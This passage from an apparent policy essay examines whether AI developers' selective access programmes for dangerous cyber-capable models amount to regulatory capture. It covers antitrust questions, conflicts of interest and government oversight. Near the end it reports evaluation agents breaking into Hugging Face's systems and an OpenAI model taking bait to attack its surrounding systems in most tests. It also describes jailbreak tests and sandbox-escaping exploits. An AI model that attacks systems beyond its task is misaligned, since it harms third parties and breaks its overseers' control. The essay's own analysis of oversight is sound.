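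Delegation occurs when the state gives a private body a public power. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise and oversee private organisations that would certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The certifiers would get their authority from a statute, whereas Anthropic had no such grant of power when it chose the Glasswing partners and controlled access because it owned the model. Developers could still capture a delegated body, for example by taking their business to the most lenient certifier, and Ball includes safeguards against this. American banking has had a similar problem with public agencies. Kwak describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was partly funded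 by fees from the banks it supervised, seemed to attract them with the promise of lax regulation.

Displacement occurs when a voluntary scheme prevents, delays or weakens a binding rule that lawmakers would otherwise have made. It can happen without anyone intending it. Legislators may see a working access programme and decide that a law is no longer urgent, even if the company running the programme would welcome one. Companies sometimes do intend it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites research by the legal scholar Kate Klonick finding that social media companies policed their users' posts partly to forestall government regulation.

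To show that a voluntary scheme displaced regulation, one has to identify the rule that was lost and give reasons to think it would have passed. A company's hope of avoiding regulation does not establish displacement if no regulation was coming. Displacement is not always bad for the public, since the voluntary scheme may work better than the rule would have.

### Can anyone capture a regulator that does not exist?

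Read literally, the definition of regulatory capture requires an existing agency or rule. A developer that fills a gap in the law, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, therefore does not meet the literal definition, however self-serving its choices are.

The absence of a regulator may itself be the result of capture, because an industry can capture the legislature that would have created one. Carpenter and Moss explicitly include the capture of legislatures, and they count firms that seek to avoid regulation as well as those that press for its removal. Stigler's examples of truck limits and occupational licences came mostly from state lawmakers, not agencies.

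With this answer, the critics' argument can hold in principle, but they still have a lot to prove. American bills fail for many reasons, including the Senate's filibuster, disagreement between the two chambers, a presidential veto and inertia. Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation by elected lawmakers is less likely to meet their definition of capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can approve or reject the lawmakers. Critics therefore need to identify a particular bill, give evidence that it had a real chance of passing, and explain who worked against it. New York's RAISE Act, which lost its ban on risky releases before it passed, is a better place to start than the general lack of law. Removing the ban favours developers, but we cannot tell from the early and final texts who had it removed or whether the ban would have served the public.

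The difficulty disappears when an agency has a power and chooses not to use it. Congress passed a law in 1994 to protect borrowers with certain expensive home loans, but the Federal Reserve later decided not to examine mortgage lenders that were not banks. Kwak argues that this decision seems to contradict the law's intent, since the law applied to a type of loan regardless of who the lender was. If the European Commission left its new power over dangerous models unused in a serious case, investigators could likewise judge its inaction against the statute.

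### Four cases

Suppose a country has no law on access to dangerous AI models, and a developer restricts such a model to users it chooses. This is self-regulation. The developer may choose badly or favour its own customers, but it has not changed public policy. If lawmakers then drop a bill because the arrangement seems adequate, it has also displaced regulation. Showing capture would require evidence that the developer intended that result and that it left the public worse off.

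Suppose the developer lobbies against a bill and offers its access programme as an alternative. This could be corrosive capture of the legislature, and the lobbying is evidence of intent and action. The critic must still show that the bill would have served the public and that the lobbying helped to defeat or weaken it. A developer that helps to stop a badly designed bill has not captured the legislature. If the bill never had enough votes to pass, the lobbying did not change the outcome.

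A developer may instead lobby for a strict law that only it can afford to obey. This resembles the capture Stigler described, because the law would keep competitors out. Yet strict rules can both protect the public and favour large firms. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman makes this point about the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which established companies can meet more easily than small ones. The question is whether the law imposes costs that safety does not require. Capture is weak if the public gains from the law but less than it could have, and strong if the public would be better off without it. If the costs are necessary, the law is a good one, even though the developer profits from it. Dickinson warns that laws aimed at particular technologies tend to entrench large incumbents, but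 that general tendency does not show that a particular law is a case of capture. California's frontier AI law, for instance, reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, so it is poorly suited to shutting out small competitors.

In the last case, a government tells a developer which users to admit and which to refuse. The state is controlling the firm, so the developer's obedience alone is not capture. The government may still choose unfairly or for political reasons, but that would be a different failure. The order could be capture if the developer had sought it to hurt a competitor, or if another company had persuaded the government to issue it. Officials may also depend on the developer to tell them what the model can do, which could let the developer shape the orders it receives. An investigator would then need to know who proposed each restriction and what evidence the officials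 had checked themselves.

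## Whether choosing partners makes a developer a regulator

The critics' case against access programmes comes down to four premises:

1. Deciding who may use a dangerous capability, and on what terms, is a regulator's task.
2. The developer decides by its own criteria and answers to no outside body.
3. The developer's interests diverge from the public's.
4. The arrangement displaces binding rules.

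Critics conclude that developers regulate themselves at the public's expense.

A critic who can't establish the fourth premise may still have a less serious complaint than capture, which is that a private company holds a public kind of power and could misuse it.

Diverging interests alone do not establish capture. A doctor who owns a pharmacy has a reason to overprescribe but may still prescribe only what the patient needs. Critics therefore have to show that a developer's interests affected who got access or on what terms.

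### How an access programme resembles a licence

Morphine, like a model that finds software flaws, can do good or harm depending on who has it. American doctors must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency, to prescribe morphine. The agency decides whether to grant each registration, sets rules for storing the drug and keeping records, can inspect those records, and can revoke the registration of a doctor who breaks the rules. This kind of licensing combines permission, conditions, monitoring and sanctions.

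Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has all four. An organisation needs Anthropic's permission, and in the two higher tiers it can add only members of the team it named in its application. A firm that wants to use Claude in a security service for clients must give Anthropic the name of a company officer who signs off on the arrangement. Anthropic keeps data to monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access. The penalty for exceeding the approved number of users on Anthropic's developer platform is immediate, and the customer loses the extra access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

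Project Glasswing also had conditions. Anthropic first required partners to keep their work confidential, then relaxed the terms so that they could share findings with other security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic was therefore deciding what a bank could tell its supervisor about flaws it had found with the model.

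Despite this likeness, the two differ in who sets the rules and how decisions can be challenged. Congress set the factors that the drug agency must weigh, while Anthropic wrote its own criteria. A doctor who faces losing a registration can ask for a hearing and then go to court, but an organisation that Anthropic turns down can only apply again.

Anthropic's control is also narrower than a licensing agency's, because it covers only the use of Anthropic's own product and not a whole activity. A doctor without a registration can't lawfully prescribe morphine, whoever makes it, but an organisation that Anthropic refuses can still lawfully search its own software for flaws with a competitor's model, an open model or no model at all.

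### When a seller may refuse a customer

Defenders of the programmes can therefore reply that Anthropic is only choosing its customers. A shop does not become a chemicals regulator by refusing to sell a stranger a large quantity of acid. In a 1919 case about the soap maker Colgate, the US Supreme Court recognised a manufacturer's general right to choose whom it deals with, provided it is not trying to create or keep a monopoly. Anthropic could also have kept Claude Mythos Preview to itself, and it would be odd if selling to fifty organisations made it more of a regulator than selling to none.

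This reply is right about Anthropic's legal position, but it works best where a refused customer can go elsewhere. A power company without access to Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 had no equal alternative. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites results from ExploitBench, a test in which models try to build working exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model. The Chinese model GLM‑5.2 scored 21.4.

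A refusal can also hurt people who never dealt with Anthropic. If attackers shut down a power grid through a flaw that the model would have found, hospital patients suffer. For similar reasons, the law generally requires an electricity company to serve everyone in its area who pays. Its customers can't easily live without power, and there is rarely a second network. AI developers have no such duty. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes private companies that set the rules of digital life as having "power akin to government". The fewer substitutes an AI developer's customers have, the better that description fits.

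How much harm a refusal does depends on what access achieves. Mosk studied thirteen organisations (Anthropic, its eleven launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) and compared them mainly with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms barred throughout. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. They repaired reported flaws as quickly as before.

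The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds because disclosures rose while the number exploited did not change. This does not show that attacks became rarer, but it does suggest that publishing so many more flaws did not help attackers. Mosk acknowledges that the comparison has weaknesses, since Anthropic did not choose its partners at random and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. Still, the increase in disclosures is large enough to suggest that access helped software makers.

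It is less clear how much a grid operator loses by being excluded. When Microsoft or Cisco repairs a flaw, every operator that installs the patch benefits, whether or not it has access to the model. Mosk could observe the repairs but not whether users installed them. An excluded operator still cannot use the model to search the code and settings unique to its own systems.

Excluded software makers also received some unplanned help. Independent researchers who earn money by reporting flaws had no access to Mythos Preview, so they were competing with partners that did. Mosk found that researchers who had previously worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Anthropic's choice of partners thus changed which software independent researchers examined, without instructing them. Regulators'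 decisions often have indirect effects like this, but so does any important new product.

The advantage of access does not last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of similar ability within six to twelve months. But it also expected to face the same choice again as models improve. Each new lead could therefore give some developer a period in which its choice of customers can have consequences as serious as a regulator's decision.

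### The politics of a reasonable criterion

Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior officials before the April launch, including the federal cybersecurity agency and the centre that tests AI models for the government. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* adds that it was unclear whether the government had accepted Anthropic's offer of help with an evaluation. A briefing does not give officials a say in the decision. The US government has since intervened in several access decisions, in what AEI, an American think tank, calls "an ad hoc licensing regime". The second premise therefore describes April better than the months that followed.

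The lack of an outside body matters when something goes wrong as well as when a developer chooses its partners. Just Security mentions reports from April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic had no licensing body to answer to, whereas a laboratory that let unauthorised people into its store of dangerous material would have to explain itself to its licensing body and could lose its licence.

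Better procedures might not be enough, because even a careful company with a reasonable criterion would arguably have to make political choices that no company has the standing to make. Suppose a developer wants to protect democracy, so it gives democratic governments early access to a model with dangerous hacking skills. They can then strengthen their defences before the model becomes widely available, so that nobody can use it to help overthrow them. This aim seems decent, and it fits the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask companies to avoid contributing to abuses and to investigate whether their business might do so.

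The developer must decide which states are democratic enough to receive access. Political scientists disagree about how to measure democracy, and judging a state is harder while events are still unfolding. If two rival groups claim to be a country's government, giving access to either one means taking a side, and refusing both may let the stronger group win. If an ally starts to jail its opposition, someone at the company must decide when to end its access. A powerful undemocratic state may also threaten a smaller neighbour to make it share its access.

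One objection is that the criterion is too ambitious. A company could instead adopt the doctor's rule of "first, do no harm" and offer new models first to credible defenders of the common good. This is simpler, but people disagree about who the credible defenders are. An American company may choose the firms whose software American consumers use, while a citizen of a medium-sized country may think the national cybersecurity agency has a better claim.

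Anthropic's record supports part of this argument. Mosk notes that all the launch partners are headquartered in the United States. In September 2025, seven months before the launch, Anthropic had already denied access to companies majority-owned by entities in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. Mosk calls the restriction private but compares it to an export control, because it divides access to a strategic technology along geopolitical lines. The June expansion to more than 15 countries reduced the American bias, but choosing partners was still a political decision.

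Anthropic could answer that it asked how many people depend on a piece of software, and so avoided judging governments. That question is more technical, but it still favours people in larger countries. A country of six million people can never have 100 million at risk from an attack on its own grid, however much they depend on the power.

If companies lack the standing to make these choices, the remedy is to make access decisions accountable. The argument includes four conditions for this. An external body would write the criteria developers must use to justify their decisions. An independent regulator, appointed by a democratic body, would oversee them. No developer would decide alone who gets the most advanced capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute would have a right to examine the most advanced models and could refer them to a regulator that could block public access until cyber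 defences had caught up.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme meets the conditions on external criteria and independent oversight. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body joining companies and governments "might be the ideal home" for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term, but it did not say that this body should decide who gets its models. An applicant rejected by one programme can try the other, but each developer still has the main say over access to its own model.

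The argument is weaker as a criticism of what Anthropic did in April. The company could release the model to everybody, keep it from everybody, or choose who got access. Each option left some people more exposed than others, so any choice would have had political effects. Anthropic's lack of standing to make such choices is a good reason for a public body to review them and set rules for the next model, but not a reason to think the company should have done nothing.

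Public control would also leave some questions of fairness open. An American agency would probably put American infrastructure first too, and people in other countries could not vote out the politicians responsible. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that allied defenders will need both access to advanced capabilities and independent control of them. It recommends that countries with frontier developers encourage structured schemes that preserve access for their allies' cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders. A regulator that answered only to the US government could meet the demand for accountability and still leave those allies dependent on its goodwill.

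### What the developers gain

By June 2026, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. A security company's advantage used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, and Axios argues that it now also depends on access to models. Selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI charge for dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from criminals, and both companies were considering going public at the time. The developers therefore gain influence and money from the programmes, but this does not show that they chose badly, since a company can profit from a sound policy.

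A developer may also gain from the announcement itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", although he also thought people were right to be alarmed about its implications. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had presented as a breakthrough. Detecting a known flaw is easier than searching a whole operating system for unknown ones, so this does not prove that the smaller models were equally dangerous.

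Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic was considering investment offers that valued it at more than $900 billion, up from $380 billion in February. Its revenue was growing very quickly, so we can't tell how much the publicity contributed to the valuation. But a company raising money has a reason to describe its model as uniquely powerful, and the same description justifies restricting access to it.

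A rule in Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, shows more directly how safety and commercial advantage can overlap. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with filters that passed risky requests to an older, weaker model. Users saw a notice when this happened, except when the filters flagged possible distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers). AI researchers accused the company of misleading users and obstructing open research, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible too on 11 June.

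Anthropic had a security reason to prevent distillation, which can spread dangerous skills to models without safeguards. It also had a commercial reason, because distillation lets competitors copy an expensive product cheaply. The episode concerned a public model, not the choice of partners, but it shows that a developer can write a rule that serves both purposes and hide how the rule works. It also shows that public criticism can get a rule changed within two days, at least when users discover it.

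A developer's interests also overlap with the public's in other ways. A disastrous attack with Claude would damage Anthropic's reputation and invite strict laws, so the company has its own reasons to keep the model from criminals. It has weaker reasons to include a small hospital or a rural water company, because neither brings in much revenue and the public would be unlikely to blame Anthropic for an attack on an organisation it had left out. If commercial interests distort access, they probably lead developers to neglect such organisations more than to admit dangerous ones.

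### The antitrust case against Glasswing

Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, argues that Project Glasswing may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition law that forbids companies to act together to restrain trade. She warns that partners that exchange technical information in private might begin to align their market behaviour. She adds that if they jointly keep competitors away from the model, a court could treat this as a group boycott, which can be illegal regardless of its effects.

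The harm Singh describes falls on smaller competitors. Google can use the model to repair its Chrome browser while a smaller browser maker has to wait. When such models become widely available, attackers will find more flaws in the smaller company's browser, and customers may leave it for Google's. The security company CrowdStrike, a launch partner, gains a similar lead over smaller security firms. Singh also recalls that OpenAI held back its model GPT‑2 as possibly too dangerous, and that the large-scale harm OpenAI feared did not follow the model's release. She thinks someone other than the developer should check whether security requires a restriction.

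Her proposed remedy already exists. Companies can describe a planned collaboration to the US Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued these letters to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. For Glasswing, a review could limit the information that partners exchange, set an end date for their exclusive access, and stop them from using the model to improve their commercial products. The letter would make a later prosecution much less likely but would not rule it out.

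The boycott claim depends on who chose the partners. If Anthropic chose them alone, Section 1 would not apply, and a seller's general freedom to refuse a customer is a strong defence. Anthropic's April announcement presents access as Anthropic's to grant. In June, after weeks of work with existing partners, the company said that conversations across the software industry and with governments had informed the expansion. Cisco could harmlessly advise Anthropic on which suppliers matter most, but an agreement between them to keep out another maker of network equipment would be the kind of conduct Singh fears. The public announcements contain no evidence of such an agreement.

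Singh's worry about information seems weaker than her worry about exclusion. Partners were supposed to exchange findings and methods for repairing software, and competitors can share these without coordinating prices. After Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms, others could learn from the findings too. Singh also lists Meta and Oracle among the missing companies. But Anthropic did not name the 40 or so organisations it admitted alongside the launch partners, so the public list does not show whether either company was left out.

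Even if Glasswing is lawful, the smaller browser maker falls behind. Competition law helps only when prohibited conduct caused the problem. It offers even less to a water utility, which does not compete with any of the partners and only wants to protect its pumps. A Justice Department review could therefore prevent a cartel without settling the broader complaint about who deserves protection first.

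### The launch partners and their ties to Anthropic

If Anthropic used Glasswing to reward its business partners, the launch list may show signs of it. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) named JPMorganChase, Microsoft and NVIDIA among its investors. Amazon and Google had invested earlier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also distribute Claude, and Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. It has announced a separate computing partnership with Google and Broadcom.

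Anthropic planned to charge for the model after the free credits ran out, so all eleven partners were customers or potential customers. The table therefore lists only their other ties.

| Launch partner | Other ties to Anthropic | Would the reach of its software justify choosing it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| **Amazon Web Services** | Investor through its parent company; cloud distributor; chip supplier; competitor in AI models | Yes: many organisations run their systems on its cloud |
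| **Apple** | None listed in the announcements | Yes: operating systems and a major browser |
| **Broadcom** | Partner in supplying computing power | Yes: its VMware software runs many corporate data centres |
| **Cisco** | None listed | Yes: network equipment |
| **CrowdStrike** | None listed | Probably, but other security firms have a similar claim |
| **Google** | Investor; cloud distributor; chip supplier; competitor in AI models | Yes: Chrome, Android and cloud services |
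| **JPMorganChase** | Investor | Not by software reach; possibly by its importance to the financial system |
| **Linux Foundation** | Channel for $2.5 million in donations to open-source security | Yes: it supports the kernel used by most servers |
| **Microsoft** | Investor; cloud distributor; competitor in AI models | Yes: Windows and cloud services |
| **NVIDIA** | Investor; chip supplier | Probably: its software runs in many data centres |
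| **Palo Alto Networks** | None listed | Probably, but other security firms have a similar claim |

Six of the eleven organisations had ties to the developer as investors, distributors or suppliers. These ties alone are little reason for suspicion, because officials who chose only by the reach of each organisation's software would probably have picked most of the same names. Few companies run a global cloud service or design advanced chips, and those that do tend to make software used all over the world. AI developers also rely on them for money and computing power.

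Mosk's data give some idea of that reach. Between January 2024 and March 2026, products from the thirteen organisations in the study accounted for about 9% of the vulnerabilities Mosk counted worldwide. Attackers exploited 1.8% of the flaws in those products within two months, twice the rate for most other firms. Mosk considers this consistent with attackers concentrating on widely used products. Giving these companies the model first was therefore a sensible way to protect many people quickly.

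The two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are harder to judge. Their software has deep access to the machines it protects, so a flaw in it can be disastrous. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But Mosk lists nine other large security vendors among the firms outside the launch group, and Anthropic did not explain why it preferred these two.

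JPMorganChase raises the most questions, because it is an investor and its main business is not supplying software. Protecting it serves the public, since the failure of such a large bank could disrupt payments for millions of people. But the same is true of other big banks, including the five others in Mosk's comparison group. An official whose own organisation depended on money from one of these six banks would normally have to withdraw from choosing among them. This applies even if the official's choice was right, because outsiders could not tell whether the money had influenced it.

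The list therefore shows that Anthropic had conflicts of interest, but not that it acted on them. Partners with no tie in the table may also have had one, since Anthropic said in February that eight of the ten largest American companies were customers, without naming them. Giving competitors such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon early use of its strongest model does not prove that Anthropic was impartial, because it depended on all three to sell its products.

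An investigator looking for favouritism would need to compare organisations whose software had similar reach but whose ties to Anthropic differed. If Anthropic admitted its investors but not equally important organisations without such ties, the ties would become a likely explanation. The investigator would need the names of the other launch organisations, a list of those that asked and were refused, and the reasons for each decision. The comparison would also have to allow for a shortage of computing power. According to The Next Web, an unnamed White House official said in April that Anthropic could not serve many more users without degrading the government's access. Such a shortage might explain why Anthropic admitted few organisations, but not why it chose these companies first.

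### OpenAI's wider admission

OpenAI said it gave wider access in April because it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access" and to serve defenders "large and small". It argued that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so a company can widen access if it verifies identities and watches for misuse. It also planned to automate more of these decisions over time.

Anthropic gave reasons for moving more slowly. The Next Web article quotes the company as saying it was "not confident that everybody should have access right now". In June it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level skills. Yet it also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted around 200 organisations to Glasswing,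 so by its own estimate the programme left out nearly everyone who would probably need such a model eventually.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) prefers OpenAI's approach as a middle course. It warns that a closed model can make software defence narrow and "dependent on a vendor's private allocation decisions", while a model open to all may make attacks cheaper. Verified access with monitoring would help more defenders without giving up control. An applicant would then need to prove who it is and what it does, but would have less need to persuade a company that it is important.

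OpenAI still sets the tests and decides who passes. It admitted many people partly because the model most of them got was less dangerous. The Next Web considers even GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, which OpenAI kept for a smaller vetted group, worse than Mythos Preview at finding flaws. We can't know whether OpenAI would have given thousands of people access to a model as strong as Anthropic's.

Each company's principles also suited its position in the market. Anthropic had the strongest model, so scarcity made access to it more valuable. OpenAI had a weaker model and could win customers by letting in those Anthropic had left out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised "fear-based marketing" as a way to justify keeping AI in a few hands, and said OpenAI would "err on the side of larger releases", according to Index.vn. Altman was talking about a competitor, but a commercial motive does not make either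 company's argument wrong. If both companies published how many investors, competitors and paying customers they had refused, and why, outsiders could begin to check whether they had followed their principles or their commercial interests.

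## Self-certification by developers and users

An access programme depends on three declarations, each of which is self-certification if nobody independent checks it. The developer declares that a model is safe enough to release in a particular form, and that the organisations it admits can be trusted with more access than the public gets. The user declares that its purpose is defensive.

Self-certification is common and often works well. Many people fill in their own tax returns, and most are roughly honest, partly because the tax office gets separate records from employers and banks and can fine anyone who lies. How far to trust a declaration therefore depends on who else could check it, whether they do, and what happens if it is false.

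| Declaration | Who could check it | Who did so in late 2026 | What a false declaration risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model is safe enough to release in this form** | Government testers, independent auditors, outside researchers | The developer; government institutes for some models, by agreement | Penalties under California's act or the EU AI Act in some cases |
| **The partner is trustworthy** | Government vetting, accredited security auditors, the partner's own regulator | The developer; also the US government for Anthropic's highest tier | Damage to the developer's reputation |
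| **The purpose is defensive** | The owner of the system under test; the developer, from records of use | Mainly the developer's monitoring | Loss of access; prosecution if the user breaks the law |

### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI decides whether a model is safe enough to release by applying rules it wrote itself, the Preparedness Framework. The framework defines levels of dangerous ability, and a model that reaches a level needs stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into company or industrial systems.

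The next level is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- Without a person's help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

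The levels differ mainly in how much a human still has to do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT‑6 Astra, a model it was preparing for release.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the flaws in that test were already public, so the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack on the browser that only required the user to open one file. The attack escaped the sandbox, the sealed-off area where a browser runs web pages,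 and ran commands on the computer itself.

On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. The evidence it described was impressive but covered few products, so whether these amounted to "many" critical systems was a matter of judgement. OpenAI took the stricter view, although it had already delayed parts of the model's development and release. A company that cared only about selling quickly could have decided that the products were too few. But the rating was good publicity for the model's power.

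OpenAI then judged whether its safeguards were good enough, using a much vaguer standard. It concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI's separate filters and monitoring may stop some of the requests that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI's announcement gives no minimum acceptable refusal rate.

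OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. In July, agents running one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI recreated the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT‑5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

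These results are useful, and an outsider could hardly have produced them without OpenAI's help. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the evaluation and judged the safeguards. It mentions outside experts who try to break the safeguards, but no outside body whose approval it needed. It also decided to give the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue users later.

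A company can also rewrite its own standard. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it announced the change and met some further conditions. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development.

California's act gives such frameworks some legal force, because a large developer must follow the one it publishes. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI had invented the 91.5% figure, the state's Attorney General might have a case. It would be much harder to argue in court that 91.5% was too low, because neither the act nor OpenAI's announcement sets a minimum.

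### Vouching for partners and their purposes

A developer knows much less about its partners than about its model. Anthropic asks organisations to attest to their security controls, such as background checks on staff, so it relies partly on partners' own claims when judging whether they are trustworthy. Accredited auditors already examine controls like these for many companies, and a developer could require a recent audit report before granting the higher tiers. A government could also look for links to criminals or foreign intelligence services that a company cannot discover. The US government currently takes part only in reviews for Anthropic's highest tier.

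Even a good check on an organisation does not guarantee that only authorised people will use the model, as the reports of unauthorised access to Mythos suggest.

The user's purpose is harder to verify. When a security firm tests a bank's systems, the bank can confirm that it agreed to the test, which is why testers commonly carry written permission. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test, but it has published no rule about contacting the system's owner.

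Written permission doesn't help distinguish researchers from criminals when the software is open source, because anyone may download it and search it for flaws. They differ in what they do with what they find, often on their own machines, where the developer can't see it.

This helps explain why both developers put so much effort into identity checks. The checks make lying riskier, because the police can find a known user after an attack, though they do not reveal what the user intends. They work best on people with a reputation or a business to lose, and less well on criminals with stolen identities or people in countries that would not prosecute.

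### Government testing by agreement

Two government institutes test models before or around release. One of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, confirmed some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview in its own simulated attack on a corporate network. This is better evidence than a developer's own tests because the institute does not sell the model. But no statute gives the institute the right to examine a model or the power to stop its release, so it relies on developers for access.

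Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. In May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* had announced similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under the centre's former name and the previous president. The agreements let officials evaluate models before release and study them afterwards. According to NIST, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models.

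Forty evaluations are a substantial amount of testing, but the total does not measure how often a developer delayed a release or changed a safeguard as a result. The centre has since replaced "AI" in its name with "Super Intelligence", the term the president prefers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the agreements as voluntary and the centre as the industry's main point of contact in government. That role probably makes companies more willing to share their models, but it also makes the testers dependent on the goodwill of the companies they test.

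Neither institute can therefore legally compel a developer to cooperate with testing or act on the results. But the European Commission can demand access to evaluate a model covered by the AI Act, and can fine a developer that refuses.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises it, each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

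- **Controls** that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- **An internal team** that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems.
- **An independent external auditor** that assesses the controls.
- **An independent committee of the company's board** that receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor.

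The accord has no legal force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

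The external auditor is the most important addition, because someone outside the company would examine its claims. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, does not explain what independence requires, and has no rules on conflicts of interest. Her criticism is right, although she runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also reports that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

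Suppose one developer hires the firm that helped design its cyber filters and asks it only to confirm that they are switched on. Another hires a firm with no other ties to it and asks it to spend three months trying to break the filters. Both developers have hired an external auditor, but only the second audit would reveal much about whether the filters work.

On 3 December officials and the signatories agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then too. The companies will therefore hire their auditors before the standards are due. Even so, the dates are an improvement,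 because it will soon be possible to ask each company which auditor it hired.

An audit could show whether a developer's filters and monitoring work, which matters a great deal for an access programme. But none of the four layers covers the choice of partners, so an auditor could approve all the controls without asking why a developer admitted one bank and not another.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. That could fix uneven audits, but Crowell & Moring warn that it may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating the pace of AI development. A public body could set the same standards without the antitrust risk.

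Existing law may give the promises some indirect force. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised an independent audit and never had one might face a claim that it deceived its customers, though one that quietly commissioned a weak audit would be much less likely to face such a claim.

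### How companies kept their promises of 2023

The accord had a predecessor in the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from fifteen AI companies in July and September 2023. These included outside testing of their models, protection against theft, and public reports on what the models could do. Apple joined in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all sixteen companies' public disclosures against detailed criteria for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was just over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places with at least 60% each.

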